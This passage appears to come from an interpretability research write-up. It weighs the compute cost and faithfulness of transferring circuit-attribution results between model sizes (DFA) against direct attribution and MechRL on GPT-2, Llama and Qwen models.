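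Both DFA and MechRL need a lot of computation up front, and for a single task an existing method needs less. MechRL measures the faithfulness of every circuit as it searches, so the policy can adjust to a behaviour it hasn't seen, whereas DFA makes one prediction from the source scores and can't correct it. However, Khadka tested MechRL only on GPT-2 Small, and the number of possible edges makes it hard to use on larger models. He had to exclude even the well-known induction circuit, because a faithful version needed about 16,000 candidate edges.

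### When does transfer cost less?

Even if training the matrix took no compute, DFA could save at most the difference in compute between the two models, which is about two-thirds of the larger model's compute from 1B to 3B and seven-eighths from 1B to 8B. Over 100 new tasks with 1,000 pairs each, DFA would use about half as much compute as integrated gradients on the 3B model and about a quarter as much on the 8B, including training.

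DFA therefore saves the most when the difference in model size is greatest, but direct attribution does much better than DFA on the 8B Llama model. DFA does better on the 3B model, but it saves less per task there. A matrix trained on five tasks might also not work for 100 unrelated ones, and training on more tasks would reduce the saving.

DFA could be worth using in three situations:

- A researcher wants circuits for dozens of behaviours in a pair like Llama 1B and 3B, and would otherwise use integrated gradients with large samples.
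- The alternative is exact patching, perhaps because attribution patching has proved unreliable on the target model.
- Someone else has already trained W, and the user can run forward passes on the target but not backward ones.

Transfer is easier to justify when the original finding takes a lot of compute to produce, as with SAEs. On Pythia 160M, starting SAE training from transferred weights saved compute, even after counting the compute used for the maps. Attribution scores take little compute by comparison. For one or a few tasks in the 8B Llama model or in Qwen, direct attribution with integrated gradients takes less compute than training W and, on average, gives much more faithful circuits.
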